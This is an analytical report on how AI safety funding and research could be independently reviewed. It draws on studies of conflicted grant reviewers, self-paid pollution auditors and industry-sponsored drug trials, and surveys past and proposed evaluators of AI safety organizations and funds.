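Conferences provide most of the formal outside review of AI safety papers. One Transformer reader claimed, without giving a count, that most participants in the MATS training program publish at a main conference, and that those who don't are doing work that doesn't interest academics. If that is right, it answers much of Ford's criticism about individual papers, though academics would still not be reviewing the work that doesn't interest them. A donor also couldn't judge from these publications whether MATS is worth its budget, because that depends on what participants would have done without the program, which conference reviewers don't consider.

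The same reader mentioned a £15 million grant program from the UK's AI Security Institute, which could afford only half of the projects it wanted to support, and a November conference that aimed to involve academics. These efforts bring in outsiders to do research rather than review it, but they may improve review later by producing professors who understand the subject and don't owe their careers to the usual funders.

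The Unjournal comes closest to what Open Philanthropy did in 2016, but for research on social questions. It pays experts to evaluate open-access papers in economics, quantitative social science and impact assessment, publishes their evaluations, and lets the researchers respond. It says it plans to evaluate at least one piece of research from every organization in its area that has received more than about $300,000 in funding linked to effective altruism. It will ask each organization to suggest a paper, and if the organization doesn't, it will choose the one that seems most influential.

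Most technical AI safety research falls outside The Unjournal's subjects, so a proof like MIRI's would have to be reviewed elsewhere. The Unjournal evaluates prominent researchers' work without asking permission, but it needs the consent of junior researchers, who may refuse when they expect a bad result. This protects junior researchers but also biases the published evaluations of their work slightly upward. Letting organizations nominate their own papers has a similar effect. The Unjournal says its evaluations are not verdicts on the organizations.

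A funder could afford to do the same for technical work. Eight reviewers at $2,000 each would cost $16,000, less than half of one percent of MIRI's 2017 grant. Time and reviewers who understand the work but have no stake in it are harder to come by. A funder that can approve a large grant within two weeks, as Coefficient Giving has done, isn't going to wait months for referees. But it could commission reviews after making the grant, choose some of the papers itself, and have the results when the organization asks for a renewal.

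## What studies of connected reviewers and paid auditors found

Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of AI safety grantmaking, so people on both sides of the argument over personal ties have mostly relied on examples. Researchers in other fields have tested whether reviewers with ties to an applicant judge better because they know more or worse because they play favorites. They have also studied what happens when an organization pays its own inspector.

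### Expertise and bias at the National Institutes of Health

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards most of its research grants on the advice of committees of working scientists. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, matched 93,558 applications for the agency's main research grant, from 1992 to 2005, with the scientists who attended the meetings where they were scored. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Such a reviewer probably knows the subject well, and may also want it to get more funding.

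Li's results concern ties milder than friendship or collaboration, because NIH rules bar an applicant's coauthors, advisers, advisees and colleagues from discussing the application or voting on it.

Good scientists get more citations, so even a fair committee would fund more of the applicants its members had cited. To separate favoritism from merit, Li used the difference between permanent and temporary committee members. Permanent members serve four-year terms, write most of the initial assessments and attend every discussion. Temporary members come in when needed and have less influence, but they are similar scientists and often serve as permanent members at other times. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Their applications were about equally good on average, but those cited by more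 permanent members had more reviewers with influence who knew their work.

Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. The NIH expects so much preliminary work that applicants often publish the research they proposed even if they don't get the grant. So she counted citations to papers that each applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them.

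In simplified form, her equation for an application's chance of funding is

chance = *a* + *bQ* + *cR* + *dRQ*

where *Q* is the application's quality and *R* is 1 if an influential reviewer is related to the applicant and 0 otherwise. If *c* is positive, related applicants do better whatever their quality, which Li interprets as bias. If *d* is positive, quality makes more difference to the decision when a related reviewer is present, which she interprets as expertise. Both can be positive at once, and Li found that both were.

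Each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1 percent, from about 21.4 to 22.1 in 100. Improving quality by a quarter of a standard deviation would have raised the chance as much. But committees were over 50 percent more responsive to quality when at least one permanent member had cited the applicant. Li estimated that treating these applicants as if no permanent member had cited them would remove both effects and lower the quality of the research the NIH funds by 2 to 3 percent, measured by citations and publications.

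When Li adjusted only for the meeting, each related permanent member was associated with a 3.3-percentage-point increase in the chance of funding, about five times her final estimate. Connected applicants were better scientists, which explained most of their apparent advantage.

The net benefit of expertise is small. Li (2017) wrote only that expertise "weakly" dominates bias in the published version of *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding close reviewers at around 3 percent. Reviewers may also add little when all the proposals are strong. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall and colleagues reanalyzed 102,740 highly rated NIH grants, and Lab Manager's *Researchers* reports that they found very little difference in later citations between the top-ranked projects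 and those around the 20th percentile. Reviewers could hardly rank the very good proposals, though they could tell them from very bad ones.

Li's estimate also leaves out scientists who never applied. She told Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, that researchers who expect bias against their field may put less effort into their research and applications. A funder could therefore choose well among its applicants while its reputation for favoritism discouraged better scientists from applying.

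When Li collected her data, NIH institutes funded applications almost strictly in order of score, so a reviewer who changed a score could affect which applications were funded. Cobb (2026) reports that since November 2025 the NIH has told its institutes to weigh scores alongside its priorities and budgets.

### When to exclude a partial expert

An invented example shows how a reviewer can be both more accurate and more biased than a stranger. A fund receives 100 proposals in a narrow field, 30 good and 70 weak. Each grant costs $100,000, and the fund values a good project at $300,000 and a weak one at nothing. The stranger recommends 18 of the good proposals and 14 of the weak ones. An expert who knows the applicants' work can spot 27 of the good ones. If she were impartial, she would recommend those and only seven weak ones, but she likes to see her own area funded.

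| Reviewer | Good projects funded | Weak projects funded | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 18 | 14 | $3.2M | $2.2M |
| Impartial expert | 27 | 7 | $3.4M | $4.7M |
| Partial expert | 27 | 21 | $4.8M | $3.3M |
| Very partial expert | 27 | 40 | $6.7M | $1.4M |

The partial expert wastes $700,000 more on weak projects than the stranger does. The fund is still $1.1 million better off with her, because she finds nine good projects that he misses. Excluding her would be better only if she recommended more than 32 weak proposals.

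That assumes the fund can afford everything she recommends. If it has money for only 32 grants and picks them at random from her 48 recommendations, it will on average fund 18 good projects and 14 weak ones, the same as the stranger would have delivered. On a fixed budget, 21 weak recommendations are already enough to cancel her advantage, because each one competes with a good project for money.

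A fund would do best with an expert's knowledge and none of her bias, but Li told the American Economic Association that getting one without the other is a much harder problem. In her model, a committee that knows a reviewer is biased will still follow the reviewer's advice on related applications if the bias is small, because the advice is informative. Above a certain level of bias, the committee ignores the advice and loses the reviewer's expertise. Disclosure works similarly, since colleagues who know about a tie can discount the advice, but they have to guess by how much.

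### Advisers, coauthors and looser ties in Spain

Li's study can't show what happens when close collaborators judge each other, because the NIH doesn't allow it. Spain's national exams for academic promotion did allow it, and they assigned evaluators to committees at random, so chance decided whether a candidate faced a former adviser or seven strangers. Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, used this random assignment to measure how much a connection to an evaluator affected a candidate's chances of promotion.

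In a 2012 discussion paper, Zinovyeva and Bagues estimated that having a coauthor or adviser on the committee helped a candidate as much as a research record one standard deviation stronger. If records follow a bell curve, that is like moving from the middle of the field to ahead of 84 percent of it. Weaker ties, such as having an evaluator who had sat on the candidate's thesis committee, helped about a quarter as much.

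In an October 2012 draft, Zinovyeva and Bagues reported that people promoted with the help of a weak tie later published more than others promoted at the same time. Their evaluators apparently knew something good about them that the application didn't show. People promoted with the help of a strong tie had worse research records, both before and after promotion. In the 2015 version, they concluded that bias outweighs any extra information when the evaluator is the candidate's PhD adviser, colleague or coauthor.

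Later research partly supports this. *Promotion through Connections* reanalyzes the Spanish data with a method that needs no information about later careers. Evaluators who know a candidate only from her résumé will decide roughly as it suggests. Those who also know her personally will sometimes act on things the résumé doesn't mention, so their decisions will look more random to an outsider who has only the résumés. Favors, by contrast, raise connected candidates' success rate without adding this randomness. The paper finds signs that evaluators both did favors and used personal knowledge, consistent with the evidence from careers five years after promotion.

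### Reviewers who are harsher on their own field

Closeness to a reviewer's expertise doesn't always help an applicant. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking across and looking beyond the knowledge frontier*, ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned 142 evaluators to 150 proposals. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Foss (2014), in *Evaluating New Ideas*, contrasted this with the folklore that economists on funding panels routinely reject everyone else's projects. Krisch, in *Tough Crowd*, described another study in which the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew the field best.

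These results seem to contradict Li's, but the researchers measured different things. Li's related reviewers had cited the applicant's work, whereas Boudreau and colleagues measured how close a proposal was to the evaluator's knowledge. A specialist may notice flaws that a generalist would miss and still favor people whose work she has built on. The experiment by Boudreau and colleagues doesn't show whether the harsher scores were more accurate.

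Reviewers also influence each other's scores. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports two further experiments, in which 369 evaluators from seven universities judged 97 projects and then saw scores attributed to other reviewers. Evaluators were more likely to lower their scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones. Whether the other reviewers worked in similar fields made no measurable difference. If AI safety grantmakers behave the same way, one skeptic who speaks early could get an unusual proposal rejected, which is a reason to collect scores before discussion.

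### Auditors whom factories choose and pay

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to have their pollution audited, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client to a more lenient rival. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment. Of the 473 plants in the sample, about half kept the old system and the rest got a reformed one:

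- **Random assignment:** plants could no longer choose their auditors, so an auditor couldn't win business by being lenient.
- **Central payment:** auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool, so a plant couldn't withhold payment over a bad report.
- **Back-checks:** independent technical staff repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, so a false reading might come to light. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

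Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the reformed system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to see accurate reports.

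The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, because the treated plants got random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks together. Central payment might have achieved little if plants had still chosen their auditors. The experiment also compared reformed audits with corrupt ones, so the reforms would probably bring a smaller improvement where auditors were already fairly honest.

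### Drug trials that manufacturers sponsor

Medicine has much more data on who pays, though most of it comes from comparisons rather than experiments. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies of drug and device trials for Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence. It covered 75 papers that compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

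Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were about 27 percent more likely than other trials to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often, with a risk ratio of 0.83 (95 percent confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98) across six papers. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks for bias, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, could not explain the difference. These checks would miss some of the ways a company can influence the outcome, such as comparing its drug with too low a dose of a rival.

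The review does not establish how much sponsorship inflates a drug's measured effect. Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes* notes that 19 papers addressed this, but their results varied and the reviewers could not combine them. Companies may also sponsor trials of drugs that already look promising, which would produce more favorable results without bias.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examines 409 influential trials with industry funding. Results favored the sponsor's product in 92 percent of the trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Only five of the 409 had made their data available, so outsiders could rarely check the favorable results.

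Industry sponsorship doesn't always go with favorable results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* looked at mostly animal studies of statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, and found favorable results in nine of 19 with industry funding and 18 of 25 without it. The risk ratio was 0.74, with a confidence interval of 0.44 to 1.23, so the difference could be due to chance. A real difference would make commercial sense, though, because a company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if an early study wrongly makes a drug look good. Similarly, an AI company has good reason to want honest results from a private test that helps it fix a model before release, and less reason to want them from a test it will cite in public.

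### How far the findings apply to AI safety

The distinction between strong and weak ties probably applies to AI safety grants. A grantmaker who has read and cited an applicant's work resembles Li's reviewers, whose knowledge slightly outweighed their bias. A former adviser or frequent coauthor resembles the Spanish evaluators, whose bias dominated. None of these studies measured romantic relationships or shared housing, but those ties probably distort judgment at least as much as coauthorship does. Li's result therefore gives little support for letting a housemate vote, since the NIH had already excluded much more distant colleagues.

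The NIH and Coefficient Giving differ more in the number of judges. The average NIH meeting had 30 reviewers, two of whom had cited a given applicant, so the others could outvote a biased colleague. At Coefficient Giving, usually only one colleague has to approve an investigator's grant, so any bias has much more influence. But excluding one of the two people who understand a narrow subject also loses more knowledge than excluding one of 30. As the number of experts falls, bias does more harm and recusal loses more knowledge, and these studies don't show which effect grows faster.

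Li could also use citations to measure quality, which AI safety funders can't easily copy. Biomedical papers collect most of their citations within a few years, from a large profession. In AI safety, many of the people who cite a paper may share its author's assumptions, and perhaps the same funder. Citations would then partly measure the insularity that a researcher was trying to detect.

Small samples are another obstacle. Reliably detecting an effect as small as Li's would take about 60,000 applications from people with ties and as many from people without them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest panel received about 200 in total. A bias as large as the one toward Spanish coauthors would be much easier to detect, so a funder with a few years of complete records could at least test for one that large. The method in *Promotion through Connections* would work well for this because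 the funder wouldn't have to wait for outcomes. But it requires records of rejected applicants and of everyone's ties, which funders keep private if they have them at all.

Evidence about paid auditors applies more directly to organizations that test AI models than to grantmakers, because a second team can check a result by running the same test on the same model, much as a second inspector can measure the same chimney. An evaluator whom the developer chooses and pays, as Anthropic does with Accenture, is in a similar position to a Gujarat auditor under the old system. METR takes no payment for evaluations, which removes one of the two incentives, but Anthropic still chose to give it access.

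Random assignment would be harder, because it requires several qualified evaluators. The law also required Gujarat's plants to accept audits, while AI companies have mostly admitted evaluators voluntarily and could refuse one they hadn't chosen. Nobody has an instrument that could take a second reading of how much a grant-funded project reduced the risk from AI. A funder could have a second person repeat the investigation without seeing the first person's verdict, but the two might agree only because they made the same mistake.

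## Independent evaluators: what has been tried and proposed

Repeating a funder's investigation is more useful if the person doing it doesn't work for the funder. Donors to global health charities can read GiveWell's estimates of what each charity achieves. Several people have tried to do the same for AI safety, but nobody has kept it up. How far an outsider can rely on such an attempt depends on who pays for it, who chooses the subjects, how much the evaluators can see, how well they understand the work, and whether they can publish without the subject's consent.

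### Larks's yearly reviews

Larks (2022), in *Larks's Quick takes*, announced that he would stop reviewing AI safety organizations. Larks, who posts on the EA Forum under that name, published a long literature review and charity comparison every year from 2016 to 2021. He compared what each organization had produced, mainly its papers, with its budget, much as a stock analyst would. He also divided its cash and promised grants by its budget for the following year to see how urgently it needed money.

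Larks worked from public papers and a few emailed questions, and he showed drafts to more than 20 organizations. He thought this made him relatively unbiased, because inside information favors the people a reviewer is close to. But this method left gaps. In 2021 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford could not share its finances, apparently because the university had banned it from fundraising. He also did not check every proof he read about, and the 2016 review of MIRI had shown how much a careful referee can find in one.

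He acknowledged that he mostly followed the habit of ignoring bad research instead of criticizing it, partly because he disliked conflict. He worried that the habit misled newcomers, and several times he had learned only by chance that people he respected thought poorly of work he admired.

Larks had once criticized others for being lax about conflicts of interest. By 2021 he had many of his own, and another ethical obligation kept him from listing them, so he told readers to assume that he could have a conflict with any organization in the review. He said he was donating to the LTFF but refused to call this a recommendation. He wrote that the fund's public disclosure had been weak that year but its private disclosure to him had been adequate, and most donors did not have that private information.

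When Larks stopped his review, he said that it took too much time, that he had too many conflicts, and that large funders had made it less useful to small donors. If Open Philanthropy plans to give a lab the $2 million it needs and a small donor gives $10,000, Open Philanthropy can give $10,000 less. The donor has in effect paid for whatever Open Philanthropy funds next, so it hardly matters which Open Philanthropy grantee the donor picks. If the large funders have rejected an organization, a small donor who disagrees is likely to be wrong. If they have never heard of it, Larks probably couldn't help either.

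The middle step is the weakest, because it treats a rejection by a large funder as good evidence about quality. If several funders share friends and assumptions, their rejections are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. An outside reviewer is most useful in that situation, provided the reviewer doesn't share those friends.

One reader of Larks, in *Larks's Shortform*, informally offered to take the review over, but nobody had replaced it three years later.

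### Sempere's review of past grants

Nuño Sempere tried a different method in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), checking what had come of grants from two Long-Term Future Fund rounds that were at least two years old. He searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee, mostly without contacting anyone, and compared what he found with what the fund could have expected.

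| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40 percent, which he found disappointing but possibly right for a fund that takes risks. Eleven of the 23 grants (48 percent), with 41 percent of the money, at least met expectations. The true share of grants could be as high as 74 percent, because he found very little about six grantees. When he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that a few people had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

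In one of Sempere's examples, the fund had given $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. A quick search showed that his average views per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. He added that the grant's value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which he couldn't tell.

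Although he was an outsider, he left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. He also chose not to publish his verdicts on individuals, apart from two examples, because a mistaken public verdict could do a person disproportionate harm. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, and some found it at least somewhat useful, but the fund's donors mostly couldn't check his judgments. The review covered fewer than 3 percent of the 820 or more grants that the LTFF had made by the time it closed.

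Eight days later, Sempere (2021) evaluated organizations in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*. He mostly skipped those that Larks covered, so few of the organizations he evaluated were AI safety organizations in the strict sense. He had wanted to see whether numerical estimates could work for this kind of charity, but he did not get to the point of producing comparable numbers for any of them.

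Sempere's test of ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, shows why. ALLFED's own model gave about 95 percent confidence that the next dollar would do more good there than in AI safety. Sempere kept the model's structure, replaced inputs he disagreed with, and got about 50 percent. He still thought the cause deserved an organization, but he doubted the quality of ALLFED's research because some colleagues doubted it. He suggested that independent experts could settle that question.

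He was less careful with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. He skimmed its researchers' past work and sorted the researchers by whether they were "aligned" with his values. He judged five aligned, was unsure about four, and classed 14 as unaligned or unproductive. Commenters called this "almost unfairly subjective". Carla Zoe Cremer had criticized funders for using the same test, and an outside evaluator who applies it will reproduce the field's preferences.

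Sempere published his own error rate, which few grantmakers do. He counted two significant mistakes and about half a dozen minor ones in his review of the LTFF grants, and significant errors on at least three of the ten posts he covered in another evaluation.

### Giving What We Can's evaluations of funds

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income and advises them where to give it, has evaluated charity evaluators since 2023. It can't examine every charity, so it decides whose recommendations to trust. Its staff start with a general list of questions and request documents, then identify the questions that would decide the matter and ask the evaluator to comment on them. They investigate until they feel able to justify a decision, and share their thinking with the evaluator along the way to avoid surprises.

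It chose its 2023 subjects by surveying 16 fundraising organizations and by looking at where its donors already gave and whom it already trusted. This makes the results useful to its donors but favors funds with an established reputation.

Two of the six subjects, the LTFF and Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, gave money to AI safety. In *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, Townsend (2023) approved of Longview's processes and network and thought its grants were plausibly highly cost-effective. He found no clear reason to prefer either fund to the other, so Giving What We Can recommended both and split its own catastrophic risks fund equally between them.

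Longview let the evaluators see internal documents that neither Larks nor Sempere could have obtained. They read some or all of the reasoning behind six past grants or investigations, but saw only one case that Longview had considered thoroughly and then turned down. Anyone checking for favoritism needs to see the rejections too, because a fund that favors its friends can still have good reasons on file for every grant it makes.

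Townsend listed the other limits himself. His organization had started the Longview fund in 2022, chosen Longview to run it and written its publicity. It gave up that role partway through the evaluation. His team lacked deep expertise in catastrophic risks and had about ten researcher-days for each subject, much of which went on planning and correspondence. The verdict is therefore best read as the view of two generalists who found nothing alarming in a week. Readers couldn't see the details of individual grants, so Townsend warned that they would have to trust his judgment to a significant extent.

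Reviews of other funds show that this method can find fault. In *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025), Giving What We Can explained why it would not yet rely on the Happier Lives Institute, which looks for charities that improve lives instead of saving them. The institute published a friendly reply alongside the review. Animal Charity Evaluators changed its grant program after a critical review in 2023, and *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* (2024) reported that the program now met the standard.

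*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026), a memo by a Giving What We Can staff member, shows that the organization was still relying on the two AI-related verdicts, both from 2023 reports, in May 2026. Both funds then closed. Longview Philanthropy explains in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that its advantage lies in advising major donors. It refers small donors to Giving What We Can's fund, which it says it has not evaluated in depth. Part of that fund's money had been going to Longview.

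In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can chose not to apply its verdict on the LTFF to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a changed scope. It had wanted to complete several new evaluations of catastrophic-risk funders in 2026 and approached eight candidates, but completed fewer than it wanted. Its *Effective Altruism Funds* page lists the Transformative AI Fund as a supported program but does not recommend it.

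### A week's work in 2025 and a platform in 2026

In *'GiveWell for AI Safety'*, Lydia Nottingham (2025) asked whether Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, could do for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health. She spent about 20 hours on the project, which was not enough to cover all of the more than 50 organizations, so she grouped them by goal. Some build checks so that companies can release AI models only when it is safe, and others build techniques to make the models safe. She chose the second group, partly because outsiders find its work harder to judge, and narrowed it to 13 nonprofits that might help with superintelligent AI.

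Only six of the 13 were publicly asking for donations, and she was "pretty unsure" how to rank them. She couldn't tell why Open Philanthropy had funded Timaeus, a research group that Manifund had supported first, but not the others, which might have been rejected or never applied. She asked Open Philanthropy and Longview to publish more of their reasoning, and found only three featured AI grants on Longview's site.

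Longview makes comparisons of the kind she wanted, but for its clients. A Longview staff member wrote in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) that it uses cost-effectiveness estimates to advise people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. Its advisers are specialists with private information, but small donors don't see its comparisons.

Longview is also not fully independent of Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy* page lists a $15.96 million grant for general support in October 2024, on top of earlier grants. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (2023)* (2023) states that a £900,000 grant was for operating costs. A donor who hires Longview for a second opinion on Coefficient Giving's choices is therefore hiring an organization whose running costs Coefficient Giving has helped pay.

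The main new attempt in 2026 is grantmaking.ai, a website that Brooks (2026) described in *We're building grantmaking.ai* as "Crunchbase meets GiveWell for AI safety" (Crunchbase is a database of startups). It would list everything a donor could fund, with reviews and endorsements. Brooks says most opportunities are hidden in insiders' emails and chat channels. Brooks also suggests that people who write good reviews could build a public record and eventually receive money to give away.

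The team tested it with a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026) invited outsiders to review applicants, with decisions running to July 28. Manifund later listed offers totaling $239,650, including $35,000 for a project on learning people's preferences and $10,000 for one on interpreting models. Reviewers who build a reputation in public have a reason to be careful, but they build it among the people they review, who may later review them.

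### Why nobody runs a permanent evaluator

In 2026 Moore counted only nine organizations in the effective giving world with at least three people working on evaluation or grantmaking. He knew of none that evaluated AI safety charities for the public, apart from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. Founders Pledge also makes its own grants, including five in the first half of 2026, mostly to strengthen independent testing of AI models and the government bodies that use it.

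In Trazzi's thread, people who work on grants gave several explanations. The most common was that there is no agreed way to measure success. Michael Dickens, who writes about effective giving, pointed out that any estimate would depend on invented inputs, that readers would disagree about them, and that changing them would radically change the answer. Trazzi had asked how much a $10 million donation to a given organization would lower the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2035, and gave 0.01 to 0.1 percent as an example answer. With eight billion people alive, a reduction of that many percentage points would save 800,000 to 8 million lives in expectation, at $12.50 to $1.25 each. Someone who thinks the same organization raises the risk by a similar amount, by speeding up AI development, would get a negative estimate.

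That rules out a single ranking, but not evaluation. Giving What We Can had a dispute about values with the Happier Lives Institute, which cares more than GiveWell about improving lives. Giving What We Can applied the institute's assumptions from one report to its older figures for a malaria charity, and got a result comparable with the institute's top recommendations. The institute agreed that the inconsistency needed fixing. An evaluator could test a safety lab in the same way, by asking whether its projects make sense if its own view of AI is right. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, made a similar suggestion in the thread, that evaluators group the main worldviews and say what each implies about a given project.

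Confidentiality is a weaker excuse for avoiding independent evaluation, because it rarely prevents a trusted outsider from looking, and much AI safety research is public anyway. Longview, for example, showed private documents to Giving What We Can, which then gave a public verdict. Secrecy does limit how much readers can check afterwards. It also makes funding decisions harder, as Larks noted, because a group that asks for trust may be doing vital work or none.

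Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had worked at GiveWell, thought there were probably far fewer small and medium donors who would act on the estimates. That was reasonable in 2025 but is less so now. Moore gives two breakdowns of effective giving in 2025, one excluding Coefficient Giving and the other also excluding GiveWell. Both imply that the remaining donors gave about $100 million to reduce catastrophic risks, and his figures omit some large funders. An evaluator costing $2 million a year would use 2 percent of that. New wealth may add much more, though Moore warns that nobody knows when it will arrive. EA Funds, which was using the same prediction to raise money, cites an estimate that AI fortunes could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy.

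Large funders could also buy evaluations. When Larks stopped, a commenter argued that the review's value now lay in changing the minds of Open Philanthropy and its peers. But Austin Chen of Manifund observed in Trazzi's thread that Open Philanthropy and Longview have little reason to publish their own analyses, because they will get their money either way and publishing exposes them to criticism.

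Zabel's other argument, that AI changes too fast, is stronger. A study behind one of GiveWell's recommendations took about eight years, longer than most of the AI safety field has existed. A research area can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one political party. Estimates of future impact will become outdated, but a finding that a lab published four of the six things it promised will still be true in three years.

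Chen thought few people had the skill to evaluate these organizations, and Giving What We Can's experience supports him. Funders also hire many of the people who have it. Splitting up the job would ease the shortage, since a mathematician can check a proof and an accountant can check spending without knowing much about AI risk.

I'd expect none of these reasons to be fatal alone.

The social consequences of publishing get less attention but explain more of what happened. Larks held back his criticism, Sempere kept his verdicts on individuals private, and Chen wrote that it takes "thick skin" to criticize people in a tight-knit field. Larks's case also suggests that the problem gets worse over time, because an evaluator who gets to know a small field well enough to judge it will make friends there and may end up with conflicts of interest throughout it.

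### What each proposal would fix

With a permanent evaluator, the funder that made a grant would no longer be its best-informed judge, but the evaluator would need funding of its own. Coefficient Giving would be the obvious sponsor because, according to Moore, it is the largest single funder of groups that direct donations. An evaluator that needed Coefficient Giving to renew its funding every year would hesitate to call one of that funder's large grants a mistake. Five years of funding in advance would help. At $2 million a year, that would cost $10 million, about 1 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Fixed terms for staff would limit their friendships with the people they evaluate, but the evaluator would lose staff just as they became good at the job.

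An organization could also hire its own evaluator, and Dickens offered in Trazzi's thread to take commissions. The evaluator would get better access than an uninvited critic. But the client chooses the evaluator, as plants in Gujarat once chose their auditors, and can keep an unfavorable report private.

Paying critics would address a different imbalance, since organizations can pay staff to answer criticism that others write for free. The fee has to be the same whatever the critic concludes, or it rewards either praise or fault-finding. Payment wouldn't protect critics who fear losing a future job or grant. Nottingham suggested that Manifund help such critics by verifying experts and letting them comment anonymously or click on reactions such as "Right idea, wrong team". Donors would then know that a critic is qualified, but not whether she works for a rival, unless the platform checks that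 too.

Pooled funding separates the evaluator's pay from the organization under review. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pool for testing companies' models. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none became dependent on one company. Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on assessing AI risks and might want such funding itself.

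Pooled funding has a small precedent. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 projects, including one at Apollo Research, from a fund set up by the AI companies' industry body. A pool prevents a company from rewarding a lenient assessor with more work, but the company can still refuse access or lobby whoever runs the pool. Philanthropic funders could copy the arrangement, but the rate would have to be higher, because 0.05 percent of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion would yield only $500,000 a year.

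Panels that mix academics with people from the field would weaken the effect of shared assumptions, which disclosure and recusal cannot address. The Unjournal already does this for some research by effective altruist groups. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) contains three evaluations of a Rethink Priorities report on how GiveWell values future benefits, and a significant criticism. But academics may know nothing about AI risk or dismiss it, and some will want grants from the same funders. Giving What We Can has said it might one day study an evaluator completely outside effective altruism, but probably not until it has looked at more of those within it.

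Published forecasts would make it harder for grantmakers to remember only their successes. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that a few successes can prove the value of its program, and cites Manifund's $143,000 grant to Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. That is an impressive result for an early grant, but the larger grant shows that another funder was convinced, and a reader would need the full list of 2023 grants to judge the program.

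Suppose instead that a grantmaker writes down, for each of 40 grants, a 70 percent chance that it will meet a specific goal within two years. If her forecasts are sound, about 28 will succeed, give or take three. If only 22 do, she was probably too optimistic, since luck would produce a result that bad only about 3 percent of the time. Her colleagues could then check whether the failed grants went mostly to people she knew. This method needs no records of rejected applicants, so a funder could start with its next grant. It would not show whether she had turned down good applicants she didn't know, and she could protect her score by choosing easy goals unless someone else set them.

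Public disclosure is the easiest proposal to carry out, and the LTFF has shown that it works. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) gave the reasons for $875,150 in grants to 21 recipients, and Sempere could review that round two years later because the fund had said what it was paying for. EA Funds now promises quarterly reports on the Transformative AI Fund, with totals by cause, an impact assessment, and write-ups of representative grants, which will tell readers more than most funders do. However, the fund will choose which grants are representative, and the announcement doesn't mention conflicts of interest. A yearly count of close ties, without names, would take almost no work to add.

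### Reviewing a $5 million organization

These proposals work better together. Suppose a funder wants an independent review of a research nonprofit with a budget of $5 million a year before renewing its grant. The review could run as follows.

1. **Before the grant:** The funder makes cooperation with a review a condition of the money. It picks which grantees to review by lottery among all those of similar size, so that it can't spare its favorites.
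2. **Week 0:** The funder pays the whole cost to a host, such as a university or an accounting firm, and signs a contract that lets the host publish whatever the reviewers find.
3. **Week 1:** The host draws reviewers at random from a list of qualified people who have declared their ties. The funder and the nonprofit may each reject one name.
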